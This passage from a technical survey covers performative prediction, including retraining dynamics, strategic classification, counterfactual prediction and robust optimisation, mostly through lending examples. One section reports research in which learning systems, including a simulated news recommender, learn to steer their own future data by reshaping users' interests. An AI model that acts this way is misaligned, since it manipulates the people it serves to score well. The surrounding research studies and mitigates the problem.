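where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss curves upwards. The optimal model can make up for this only if its loss falls when the data change from D(θ_PS) to D(θ_PO). That fall is at most L_zεd, which gives the bound. So the whole advantage of the optimal model comes from changing the data.

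For the coin, with θ limited to between 0 and 1, L_z and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.028. The bound is therefore reassuring when ε is small but not very informative when ε is large. It also doesn't apply to the lender in case B that switches interest rates at a 30% prediction, because a tiny change in that lender's model can raise the default rate by 15 percentage points, and no finite ε describes such a response. In that case, one of the two stable models is much worse than the other.

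### Applicants who adapt to the model

Perdomo and colleagues show that performative prediction includes an older problem called strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision. An organisation publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features from x to the x′ that maximises the benefit of a better score minus the cost of the change. This doesn't change their true outcome, as with the lower-income applicants who present themselves as higher-income.

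Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The organisation's best move is to choose the classifier with the lowest loss after everyone has adapted, which is the performatively optimal model. Retraining does not account for how people will respond to the new model, so it can reach only a stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset of 18,357 people from the competition site Kaggle. Each person had ten features, and the simulation let them change three: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. People wanted a low predicted risk of default, θ·x′, and paid a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) to change their features. Setting the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero gives

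x′ = x − εθ

for the three features. A larger ε makes changes cheaper, and everyone shifts by the same amount.

Retraining a penalised logistic regression converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. The theorem's condition for convergence held only at the smallest value tested, 0.01, but retraining also converged at some larger values. In a version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and retraining oscillated when ε was large.

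This experiment simulated the responses of real people. The standard model assumes that applicants are perfectly informed and always make the best response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report several objections to it, most of them from work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues. The model predicts sharp jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do. If even a small share of people don't adapt, stable predictive models can cease to exist. Among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the standard one leads to the "optimal" rule with the greatest social burden, a measure of the effort and expense that a rule imposes on the people it judges. A lender that assumes everyone games its model may therefore set its requirements too high for honest applicants.

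### Looking for the optimal model

Changing θ affects performative risk by changing both the predictions on the current data and the data themselves. Retraining accounts only for the change in predictions. At the coin's stable model, the part of the risk's slope due to changing predictions is zero, but the part due to changing data is −2εθ, or −0.044, so raising θ would still reduce the risk. To find the optimum, an organisation has to learn how the data respond to θ.

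It can do this by assuming a form for the response and estimating the parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure by Lin and Zrnic, who deploy a range of models, fit a distribution map to the results, and then search for the optimum computationally. For the coin, deploying θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3 is enough. The chance of heads when X = 1 is 0.71 under the first and 0.73 under the second, so ε is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 and μ is 0.2, which gives an optimum of 0.25. Even in this simple example, 10,000 flips under each model leave a standard error of about 0.03 on ε.

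If the assumed form is right, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. If it is wrong, some error remains however many cases the lender collects. Xue and Sun try to limit the harm from a wrong assumption by using distributionally robust optimisation over a set of possible distribution maps, instead of a set of fixed distributions.

Alternatively, the lender can search for the optimum through trial deployments, without assuming a particular form for how the data respond to the model. It can deploy slightly different models, see which has the lowest loss, and move in that direction. This is reliable only if performative risk has no local minimum besides the optimum, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it can have others even when the ordinary loss is strongly convex and the data respond weakly.

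A wider search can use each deployment to rule out other models without trying them. After deploying θ, the lender sees the whole distribution D(θ), so it can calculate the loss of any other model θ′ on the same data. If it knows a limit on the sensitivity, it also knows that the performative risk of θ′ differs from this loss by at most L_zε‖θ′ − θ‖. Suppose someone has deployed θ = 0.2 for the coin and is considering θ′ = 0.9. On the current flips, θ′ has a loss of 0.664, and the difference is at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14. Its performative risk is therefore at least 0.524, above the 0.202 already achieved, so there is no need to try it.

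Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search algorithm that Jagadeesan and colleagues built on this idea. Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. In the worst case for a model with ten parameters, halving the guaranteed limit on average excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. For a lender, a rough model of how borrowers respond is probably more useful than such a search.

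Neither approach has been tested much in the real world. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. An organisation sees responses only to the models it deployed, and collecting more would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments therefore add an invented response to real data, as the credit experiment did.

### Learning and steering

A more basic objection is that a low performative risk may be the wrong goal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model now in use:

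PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They call reducing the first part *learning*, because the model gets better at predicting the current data. They call reducing the part in brackets *steering*, because it moves the data to where prediction is easier. If the coin's owner replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the first part rises from 0.2006 to 0.2014, because the new model is worse at predicting the coin as it behaved under the stable model. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.0014, to 0.2000.

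Steering can do serious harm to the people involved. Suppose a punitive interest rate would make 95% of lower-income borrowers default. A model that predicted 95% and triggered that rate would have an average squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for a model that predicted 20% and kept them on the standard rate. The first model would have the lower performative risk despite causing far more defaults. A real lender would notice the losses on its loans, but it would not see the problem in its measure of accuracy.

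Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, find the same incentive in a more general model of yes-or-no outcomes. In one of their examples, a company forecasts how well its drug works, and the forecast itself helps patients through the placebo effect. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients without this effect, and the actual cure rate is 80% of that figure plus 20% of the forecast. With ordinary retraining, the company would forecast 60%, which would be correct. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 63.3%, which would result in 60.7% of patients being cured. This is slightly more patients, but the company would be exaggerating how well its drug works, which makes it harder for patients to find the best drug.

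The comparison reverses when people react against a forecast, as drivers do when an app tells them that a road is clear. Tsoy and colleagues find that, with slow updates, ordinary retraining then moves outcomes further from where they would otherwise have been than minimising performative risk does, even though ordinary retraining ignores the model's influence on outcomes.

Steering isn't always bad. The hospital's follow-up care is meant to change the outcome, and a system that warns drivers of a collision should make its own predictions false. But accuracy doesn't show whether steering is good or bad, because cutting readmissions from 30% to 10% and raising defaults from 20% to 95% both make outcomes easier to predict.

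An organisation's potential gain from steering depends on its power over people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define *performative power* as the largest average change a firm can cause in people's data through any of its possible actions. Under certain conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. In a simple economic model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power, because users can switch. A lender whose customers have nowhere else to go can steer them more than a lender with close rivals can.

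### Incentives that appear when the training method changes

An organisation may start steering the data without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learning algorithms that could improve their scores by changing their future data. They call the incentive to do so "hidden" if the algorithm learns as though it weren't there. Ordinary training often hides the incentive, because each update depends only on the loss on the current data.

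They built two small tests. In one, a model has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current round is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, an agent that is meant to maximize only its immediate reward can give up some of it to get more in the next round. A model or agent fails if it accepts worse performance now for the later benefit.

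Models trained in the ordinary way almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often failed, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Selection favoured copies that had made their own later tasks easier. A lender could create the same pressure by running different models in different branches and copying the most accurate ones to the rest each year. This would select partly for models that had made their borrowers predictable.

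Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed in three of five runs of the agent test when set to ignore future rewards, so population-based training is not the only cause.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in the topic (a concept shift) and affected which users came back (a covariate shift). Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The result shows that changing the training method can increase drift without changing the stated goal. It doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers had built drift into the simulation.

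Their remedy is to rotate the models among separate copies of the environment, so that no model benefits from the changes it has made. In most settings of the small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. Hiding the incentive also wouldn't stop a model from changing people by accident, as the lender in case B does. A lender that cares about repayment or its borrowers' welfare has to put those outcomes into its objective, which requires knowing how each borrower would fare at each interest rate.

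## Predicting the outcome under each possible decision

A lender that knew how each borrower would fare at each interest rate would not have to keep retraining its model to account for the effects of its own decisions. It could predict each applicant's chance of default at the standard rate and at the higher rate, and then choose a rate. Changing only the rule for assigning rates doesn't change either chance, so a new rule doesn't make the predictions outdated.

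### Two default rates instead of one

A borrower has two potential outcomes, Y(0) at the standard interest rate and Y(1) at the higher one, and the lender sees only one of them. The lender needs to predict the two default rates, μ₀(x) and μ₁(x), which are 20% and 35% for lower-income borrowers in case B.

An ordinary model instead predicts the default rate in the records, which mixes the two according to the share π(x) of people who pay the higher rate. When the lender changes that share to π′(x), the observed rate moves by

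(π′(x) − π(x)) · (μ₁(x) − μ₀(x))

Suppose half of the lower-income borrowers pay the higher rate, and an ordinary model learns to predict that 27.5% of the group will default. If the lender then charges only a tenth of them the higher rate, 21.5% default, and the prediction is six percentage points too high. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call models trained on records that pool different decisions brittle for this reason. They note that the same problem arises when an organisation adopts a model built somewhere with different practices. Making a separate prediction for each decision avoids this error.

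Separate predictions for each decision also lead to better choices. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit at the standard interest rate and 1.5 at the higher rate, and a default costs three units at either. An average lower-income borrower then earns the lender 0.2 units at the standard rate (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) and loses it 0.075 at the higher rate (0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 3). A lender that knew only the old default rate of 20% would expect to earn 0.6 units at the higher interest rate. After switching to that interest rate, a lender that knew only the new default rate of 35% would expect to lose 0.4 units at the standard interest rate, and might stop lending to these borrowers altogether.

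### What the estimates assume

Liu, Raji and colleagues set out the conditions under which the lender can estimate μ₀ from borrowers who paid the standard rate and μ₁ from those who paid the higher one.

Among people with the same recorded features, the decision must be as good as random, meaning that Y(0) and Y(1) are each independent of the decision T given X. Suppose half of the lower-income borrowers have savings that nobody records. Borrowers with savings default 12% of the time at the standard interest rate and 27% at the higher rate, while those without savings default 28% and 43% of the time. The higher rate therefore adds 15 points in both groups. If loan officers charge the higher rate to borrowers without savings and the standard rate to the rest, the records show default rates of 43% and 12%, and the higher rate seems to add 31 points. If they instead charge the higher rate to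 borrowers with savings, who can better afford it, the records show 27% at the higher rate and 28% at the standard one, and the higher rate seems harmless. More records of the same kind would not help, because they cannot reveal whether such a hidden factor exists. The lender can at best calculate how much the estimate could change if a hidden factor of a given strength existed.

Recording savings would not be enough here, because every borrower with savings would still have paid one rate and every borrower without savings the other. The lender must also sometimes make each decision for each kind of person. Otherwise it has no outcomes for some combinations of decision and person, like a lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off. Even then, the estimate for a rare decision is imprecise. If only 1% of 2,000 lower-income borrowers pay the standard rate, the estimate of μ₀ is based on 20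 people and has a standard error of nine percentage points. A randomised comparison group meets both conditions by design.

The remaining condition, that the decision about one person does not affect another's outcome, can fail even when the lender randomises individuals. For example, borrowers may turn for help to relatives who are also customers. Default at the standard rate then depends on how many others pay the higher rate, so μ₀ is no longer a single number.

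Even when all these conditions hold, the two default rates are fixed only with respect to the lender's policy. A recession could raise both.

### Which potential outcome to predict

The outcome to predict depends on the kind of decision. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish opportunities, such as a loan or release on bail, from interventions, such as tutoring for students who may fail. When deciding whether to grant an opportunity, an organisation needs to know the person's risk if they get it. When offering help to people at high risk, it needs to know their risk without that help.

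The second target, here readmission without care, would end the alternation in the readmission example, where follow-up care cut patients' risk from 30% to 10% and each retrained model reversed the previous decision. The model would predict 30% in every round, so the hospital would keep providing care. But once all such patients receive care, the hospital sees no new outcomes without it and can't tell whether the 30% is out of date.

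*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) evaluates a child welfare model that predicts the risk to a child if nobody investigates the report. An ordinary model did better on the recorded outcomes, but the new model did better on estimates of what would have happened without an investigation. A comparison with social workers' assessments also favoured the new model. As Guerdan and colleagues describe the finding, ordinary models underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from the intervention, because past help has made their outcomes look good.

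Knowing who is at risk doesn't show whom the intervention would help. Suppose the hospital has a second group of patients, whose risk of readmission is 50% without care and 45% with it. Giving its 100 places to this riskier group would prevent five readmissions, while giving them to the patients whose risk falls from 30% to 10% would prevent 20. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a 2003 study of unemployment insurance in which the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the claimant gained from compulsory employment services. They still see reasons to rank people by risk, since a society may want to help the worst-off first and effects are much harder to estimate than risks.

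### When better accuracy means harm

Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a model to make this decision can harm patients while the model appears to improve. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

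In an invented example, the two groups are equal in size. Six-month survival is 60% for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The new policy cuts overall survival from 50% to 40%. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with fast-growing tumours, whom the model ranks low, now go untreated and die more often.

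The reverse happens when a policy helps people at high risk. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 30% risk of readmission and the other half have a 10% risk, and follow-up care lowers the first group's risk to 10% as well. Overall readmissions halve, from 20% to 10%. But the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would scrap the model.

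A change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting:

| Whom the new policy treats | Whom the old policy treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
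| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes a single feature with two values and an unchanged mix of patients, so a real hospital can't take the answer directly from it. In the team's simulations, though, the AUC could rise under a harmful policy even without extreme treatment effects, and the rise sometimes exceeded 0.1.

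van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% chance of the outcome, 30% have it. In the same setting, if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains so after deployment, the product (π′ − π)(μ₁ − μ₀) must be zero for both types of patient. Either their treatment hasn't changed or it makes no difference to them, so the model has not improved any decision. With many features, gains and losses among patients with the same score could cancel out, and calibration could survive a policy that had large effects. The result also concerns models of the observed rate. Separate predictions for treated and untreated patients can both stay calibrated while the policy changes.

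### Assuming that only outcomes respond

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, use potential outcomes to define a narrower version of performative prediction, which they call *outcome performativity*. They assume that people's features come from a fixed distribution, and that the chance of an outcome is a fixed function p*(x, t) of a person's features x and the decision t they receive. For the lender, p*(x, 0) is μ₀(x) and p*(x, 1) is μ₁(x). A school's forecast of who will graduate fits these assumptions well, since acting on it may change whether a student graduates but not the student's earlier test scores.

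The assumption makes the performatively optimal rule much easier to describe. For each person, the organisation chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. It doesn't have to search through whole models, and the theory doesn't require a limit on how sharply outcomes respond. The theory therefore covers the lender that switches interest rates when its prediction crosses 30%, where no finite sensitivity ε exists.

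The same predictions can also serve different goals. Suppose a repaid loan at the higher rate earned two units instead of 1.5. The average profit from a lower-income borrower would then be 0.25 units at the higher rate and 0.2 at the standard one. A lender maximizing profit would choose the higher rate, while one minimizing defaults would choose the standard rate. Both would use the same predicted default rates, 20% at the standard rate and 35% at the higher one. In the original theory, the model has to be trained again from scratch for each new goal.

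In practice p* may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler predictor can be used instead. For every goal in a chosen set, decisions based on this predictor are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. An organisation can find such a predictor with ordinary supervised learning if it has records of randomly assigned decisions. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals and rules considered.

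Random assignment is a substantial burden for a lender or a hospital. The theory also doesn't cover applicants who disguise their features or customers who leave because of a high rate, since both change the distribution of X. It can allow for some changes in that distribution if they come from outside the decision policy.

### Judging a policy by its effects

Good predictions don't improve outcomes if the staff who receive them don't change their decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomly assigned caseworkers access to a tool for recommending employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure how a system changes decisions and outcomes, since its error on past records is only partial evidence. Their education examples include an advising scheme that raised graduation at Georgia State University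 by seven percentage points and a Wisconsin early-warning system that had a weak or null effect. The difference between these two programmes is less clear in the original studies.

The advising scheme, MAAPS, was tested in a randomised trial at 11 US universities, including Georgia State. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports the results for 10,037 students who had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend college. The treatment group got an extra adviser, help planning their degrees, and prompt attention when an alert based partly on predictive analytics suggested trouble. After six years, 70% of students in each group had graduated (p = 0.69).

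The seven-point gain comes from the 964 students at Georgia State, where 68% of the treatment group graduated and 61% of the control group did (p = 0.018). If the scheme had no effect anywhere, the chance of a result this strong at one or more of 11 universities would still be about 18%. There is a reason to single out Georgia State, however, because it led the project and ran the scheme for six years, while the others stopped after three. The gain came almost entirely from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the scheme and 55% without it.

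Even at Georgia State, the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed. Most MAAPS advisers across the project began with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual load, and more time with an adviser might have helped students even without alerts. To isolate the effect of the predictions, a university would have to give both groups the same advisers and only one group the alerts.

Wisconsin's system predicts whether pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 will finish high school on time, and labels each as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied about 215,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The labels separated the pupils well, with 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But a high-risk label is supposed to bring a pupil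 the help they need to graduate on time, so this separation doesn't show that the system worked.

To estimate the effect, the team looked for jumps in graduation at the cut-offs between labels. Moving from the moderate-risk to the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, but the first also includes a gain larger than Georgia State's, so the study is better described as inconclusive than as evidence of failure. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cut-offs. If counsellors found time for labelled pupils by neglecting others, the comparison would overstate the benefit to the school as a whole.

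Earlier work had put the system's AUC at 0.86, and the later study found 0.80. We can't tell from this drop whether the help for high-risk pupils worked, because successful help would lower the AUC, but so would a model that transferred badly to new pupils.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether the state needs individual predictions. They calculate that choosing pupils from school and district data alone would raise graduation at least as much as individual predictions would, for any effect in the range they estimated. Five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

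A better test of such systems would randomise access to them. For medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing some carers at random to use the model, then comparing average patient outcomes between carers with and without it. This tests the whole chain from prediction to treatment to outcome, so it accounts for doctors who ignore the advice.

### When plain prediction is enough

Some decisions don't affect the outcome they depend on. Liu, Raji and colleagues borrow an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a person decides whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, and its benefit in each kind of weather is already known, so the person needs only a good forecast. Past records are enough to test any rule, because the weather on each day would have been the same whether or not the person took an umbrella.

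When a lender decides how much money to set aside against losses on existing loans, the amount doesn't change who repays, provided borrowers don't react to it. The lender can use an ordinary model of the default rate, corrected for any shift from outside, and would gain nothing from separate predictions for each interest rate.

Prediction can also be enough when a decision affects the outcome, if the help given works almost perfectly for everyone. The reduction in risk, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), is close to μ₀(x) when μ₁(x) is near zero, so the people at highest risk also gain the most. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that cash help to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles might be such a case, if the payments are effective enough. The organisation must still predict the risk without help, so its records must include people who received none.

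Guerdan and colleagues warn that experiments on how people use AI advice often rely on tasks where the decision can't affect the answer, such as judging the nutritional content of food. Decisions in deployed systems usually can, so a method that improves accuracy in these experiments may not improve outcomes for borrowers or patients.

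## Handling both kinds of shift at once

The rival bank of case A and the higher interest rate of case B could arrive in the same year. Applicants would then be 60% higher-income and 40% lower-income, and 35% of the lower-income borrowers would default. The overall default rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%. Either change alone would raise the rate by three percentage points, from 8% to 11%, but together they raise it by nine because the higher interest rate applies to twice as many lower-income borrowers. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar overlap in healthcare, where the population ages while deployed models cause shifts of their own.

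### Why robustness alone seems to be enough

The lender could use DRO with a set of distributions large enough to cover shift from both causes, rather than try to separate their effects. Let θ₀ be the current model, and let R be the greatest distance between θ₀ and any other model the lender is considering.

1. If the data have sensitivity ε, deploying a model θ moves them by at most ε‖θ − θ₀‖, which is at most εR.
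2. If outside changes move the data by at most a further δ, the new data lie within εR + δ of the current data.
3. Let the set 𝓑 contain every distribution within that distance. Whichever model the lender deploys, the data it then meets are in 𝓑.
4. The loss on those data can't exceed the worst loss in the set, so PR(θ) ≤ max over Q in 𝓑 of Risk(θ, Q).

The argument is correct, and the lender doesn't need to know which way the data will shift. But it only gives an upper bound on the loss, and the model with the lowest bound may not have a low loss.

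The coin that responds to its own forecast shows the difference. Its own bias is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. If the model in use is θ = 0.2, the chance of heads when X = 1 is 72%. If θ can range from 0 to 1, R is 0.8, and with no outside change the set has a radius of 0.08. The worst coin in the set lands heads 64% of the time, so DRO forecasts 64%, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.230. Once deployed, this forecast has a loss of 0.210, compared with 0.202 for ordinary training. The best forecast is 75%, so DRO moved the forecast further from the best one by lowering it from 72% to 64%.

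One reason is that the set is too large. The permitted models can produce coins that land heads between 70% and 80% of the time, but never 64%. If the designer knew this and shrank the set to match, DRO would forecast 70%, the same as ordinary training. That forecast is still not the best one, because DRO evaluates it against a 70% coin, which only a forecast of 50% would produce. The same mistake led to DRO's prediction of a 35% default rate for the lender in case B. Shrinking the set can't fix this if the set stays the same for every model, because the choice of model also determines the data.

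The set is also hard to specify. A model with dozens of parameters can have a large R. The lender may not know ε, or may use a pricing rule for which no finite ε exists.

*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) measures what a planner gains by letting the set of possible distributions depend on the decision. In one problem, a shop sets prices and orders stock, and a higher price for one product sends customers to its substitutes. In the other, a firm chooses where to open facilities, which raises demand. Letting the set depend on the decision cut average costs on new data by up to 11% in the pricing problem and 7% in the location problem. It also reduced the gap between planned and actual cost by up to 65%. For the larger pricing problems, the calculations took 2 to 25 times as long as with a fixed set.

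The simulated customers responded as the planner had assumed, so these gains depend on having a good model of the response. Rahimian and Mehrotra also gave both kinds of set the same tolerances, rather than widening the fixed sets to cover every effect of the decision, so the experiment doesn't directly test the argument above.

### When part of the data does not respond

Lee and Zrnic model both sources of shift explicitly. In round t, the data after deploying θ are

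D_t(θ) = (1 − α) · D(θ) + α · P_t

D(θ) is the usual response to the model. P_t is an outside component that can change each round but does not depend on the model, and α is its share of the data. When α = 0, this is the original theory of performative prediction, and when α = 1, all shift comes from outside. Lee and Zrnic also let α vary over time, but a constant α is enough to explain the results.

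When the lender replaces one model with another, only the first component responds. The data therefore move by at most (1 − α)ε per unit of change in the model, and the original retraining theorem applies with this smaller sensitivity. Each round of retraining brings the model closer to that round's stable model if

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

where β is the smoothness of the loss and γ its strong convexity, as before.

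Suppose a lender predicts its average loss per loan and sets interest to cover it. Borrowers default more often when interest is higher, and the actual average loss is $100 plus 1.5 times the prediction, so ε is 1.5. With squared error, β/γ is 1. If α = 0, the contraction factor is 1.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. Starting from a prediction of $0, repeated retraining raises it to $100, $250, $475 and so on without limit.

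Now suppose a government scheme fixes the interest rate on half of the loans, and these lose $100 on average. The lender still makes one prediction for all its loans. With α = 0.5, the average loss across all loans is $100 plus 0.75 times the prediction, so the contraction factor is 0.75. Starting from $0, retraining now gives predictions of $100, $175, $231 and so on, approaching a stable prediction of $400.

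The outside component can also move the stable model. If a recession raises the average loss on scheme loans from $100 to $150, the stable prediction rises from $400 to $500. The recession itself adds only $25 to the average loss across all loans. The rest comes from feedback, as the lender raises interest to cover the new losses and so causes more of them. Lee and Zrnic prove that, for constant α, the stable model moves in one round by at most

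αβ / (γ − (1 − α)εβ) · W₁(P_t, P_{t+1})

Here this gives 0.5/0.25 × $50 = $100, which is exactly how far the stable prediction moved.

If losses on scheme loans rose by $50 every year, annual retraining would never catch up. The prediction would eventually stay $400 below the stable prediction and $100 below the actual average loss. Without feedback, the same trend would leave the prediction only $25 too low.

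### How much the lag costs

Lee and Zrnic measure the cost of lagging by *regret*, the total extra loss over T rounds compared with deploying each round's stable model. Write r for the contraction factor and θ_t^PS for the stable model in round t. If performative risk changes by at most L per unit of change in the model, then for retraining

regret ≤ L/(1 − r) · (‖θ₁ − θ₁^PS‖ + Σ‖θ_t^PS − θ_{t+1}^PS‖)

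The first distance is the error at the start, and the sum is the total distance the stable model moves. If the outside world settles, total regret stays below a fixed limit, so the average per round falls towards zero. If the stable model keeps moving at a steady pace, the limit grows with every round and the average may never fall. Stronger feedback makes both parts add more to the limit, because the factor 1/(1 − r) rises from 4 when r is 0.75 to 20 when r is 0.95.

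Low regret of this kind doesn't mean that the model is good. Before the recession, the lender's stable prediction was $400. With that prediction, its own loans lost $700 on average and the scheme loans lost $100. The performatively optimal prediction was $40, and with it the lender's own loans would have lost $160 on average. If we ignore variation within each type of loan, the average squared error is ten times as high at the stable prediction as at the optimal one. The lender would track the stable model while its pricing ruined many of its borrowers.

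Lee and Zrnic therefore also analyse a method that searches for the optimal model through trial deployments. In each round, half of the population gets one model and the other half gets a slightly different one. Their guaranteed limit on regret grows with the number of parameters and with how far the optimal model moves. The guarantee requires performative risk to be convex, which is more likely when the outside share is large.

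A simulation of retraining used credit card records from 30,000 people, who could change 11 of their features to improve their scores. The outside component represented people who didn't respond to the model. Its share started at 100% and then either stayed there or fell at various speeds. When the outside component changed at random in every round, retraining had lower regret the faster that share fell. When the component never changed, regret was higher the faster its share fell, and lowest when the share stayed at 100%. These results support the theory's account of the trade-off, but because the simulation followed the mixture formula, they don't show that real borrowers fit it.

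### What the mixture leaves out

The formula doesn't fit cases A and B combined. To turn an 80/20 mix of applicants into a 60/40 mix, the outside component would have to be lower-income people making up a quarter of the total. Under the formula, their outcomes don't depend on the lender's interest rate, so 20% of them would default. The formula would give an overall default rate of 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 20% = 13.25%, but the true rate is 17%. The rival bank changed the mix of people who respond to the lender, so D(θ) itself would have to change over time.

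The lender can handle this case with methods it already has. It can count the new applicants in each income band and use a random comparison group to learn each band's default rate at each interest rate. It can then predict that 17% of borrowers will default if it keeps the higher interest rate for lower-income borrowers, and 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%) if it returns to the standard interest rate. This works because the rival affects only who applies and the interest rate affects only who defaults.

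Slow reactions are another difficulty. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions of performative prediction in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model, because applicants can change only a little at a time. A lender that changes its model once may see its data drift for several years. If it mistakes this drift for an outside trend, it will underestimate the effect of its own policy.

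### Robustness around the distribution map

A designer may have a rough idea of how people respond without knowing the details. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a nominal distribution map, which is the designer's best guess at D(θ) for every model θ. They then put a separate set of distributions around each D(θ), containing every distribution Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most ρ. Each model's robust risk is its worst loss over its own set:

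DRPR(θ) = max over Q with KL(Q ‖ D(θ)) ≤ ρ of Risk(θ, Q)

If the true response always lies within these sets, DRPR(θ) is an upper bound on the true performative risk, as in the earlier argument, except that the set now changes with the model.

This corrects the lender's mistake in case B. Suppose the lender charges lower-income borrowers a higher interest rate if it predicts that more than 30% of them will default. It believes that between 18% and 22% will default at the standard rate, and between 33% and 37% at the higher rate. The best robust prediction is 22% at the standard rate, with a worst-case squared error of 0.172, and 37% at the higher rate, with a worst-case squared error of 0.233. The lender therefore predicts 22%, which has the smaller worst-case error, and keeps the standard rate. With a single set from 18% to 37%, it would have predicted 37% and raised the rate.

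To find the worst case, Xue and Sun reweight the cases in D(θ) in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so those with higher losses get more weight. A smaller τ corresponds to a larger ρ. Their algorithm alternates between choosing τ for the current model and finding the best model for the current τ. The second step is an ordinary performative prediction problem, so the designer can use existing methods for it.

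The test used 14,878 records from the Kaggle credit data used by Perdomo and colleagues. Simulated applicants could change three of nine features. The designer assumed a response strength of 0.5, but the true strength could be anywhere from 0 to 1. As ρ increased, the model's loss varied less with the true strength. The robust model could improve the worst case most when the range of possible strengths was wide. With ρ = 0.04, it also had a lower balanced error rate (the average of the error rates among defaulters and repayers) than the non-robust model at every strength from 0 to 1. But making ρ too large raised the loss above that of the non-robust model.

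In a second experiment, the designer had seen people respond through only two of the nine features and assumed that the other seven were fixed. When that assumption was true, the non-robust model had the lower performative risk. When people responded moderately or strongly through those seven features, the robust model did better in the worst case.

A third experiment used artificial data in which 80% of people belonged to a majority group, and no linear model could suit both groups. The designer knew how people responded but not who belonged to which group. Increasing robustness narrowed the gap in loss between the groups but raised the average loss. Xue and Sun used 125 records with known group membership to choose the amount of robustness, aiming for a minority loss no more than 25% above the majority's. The result came reasonably close to this target.

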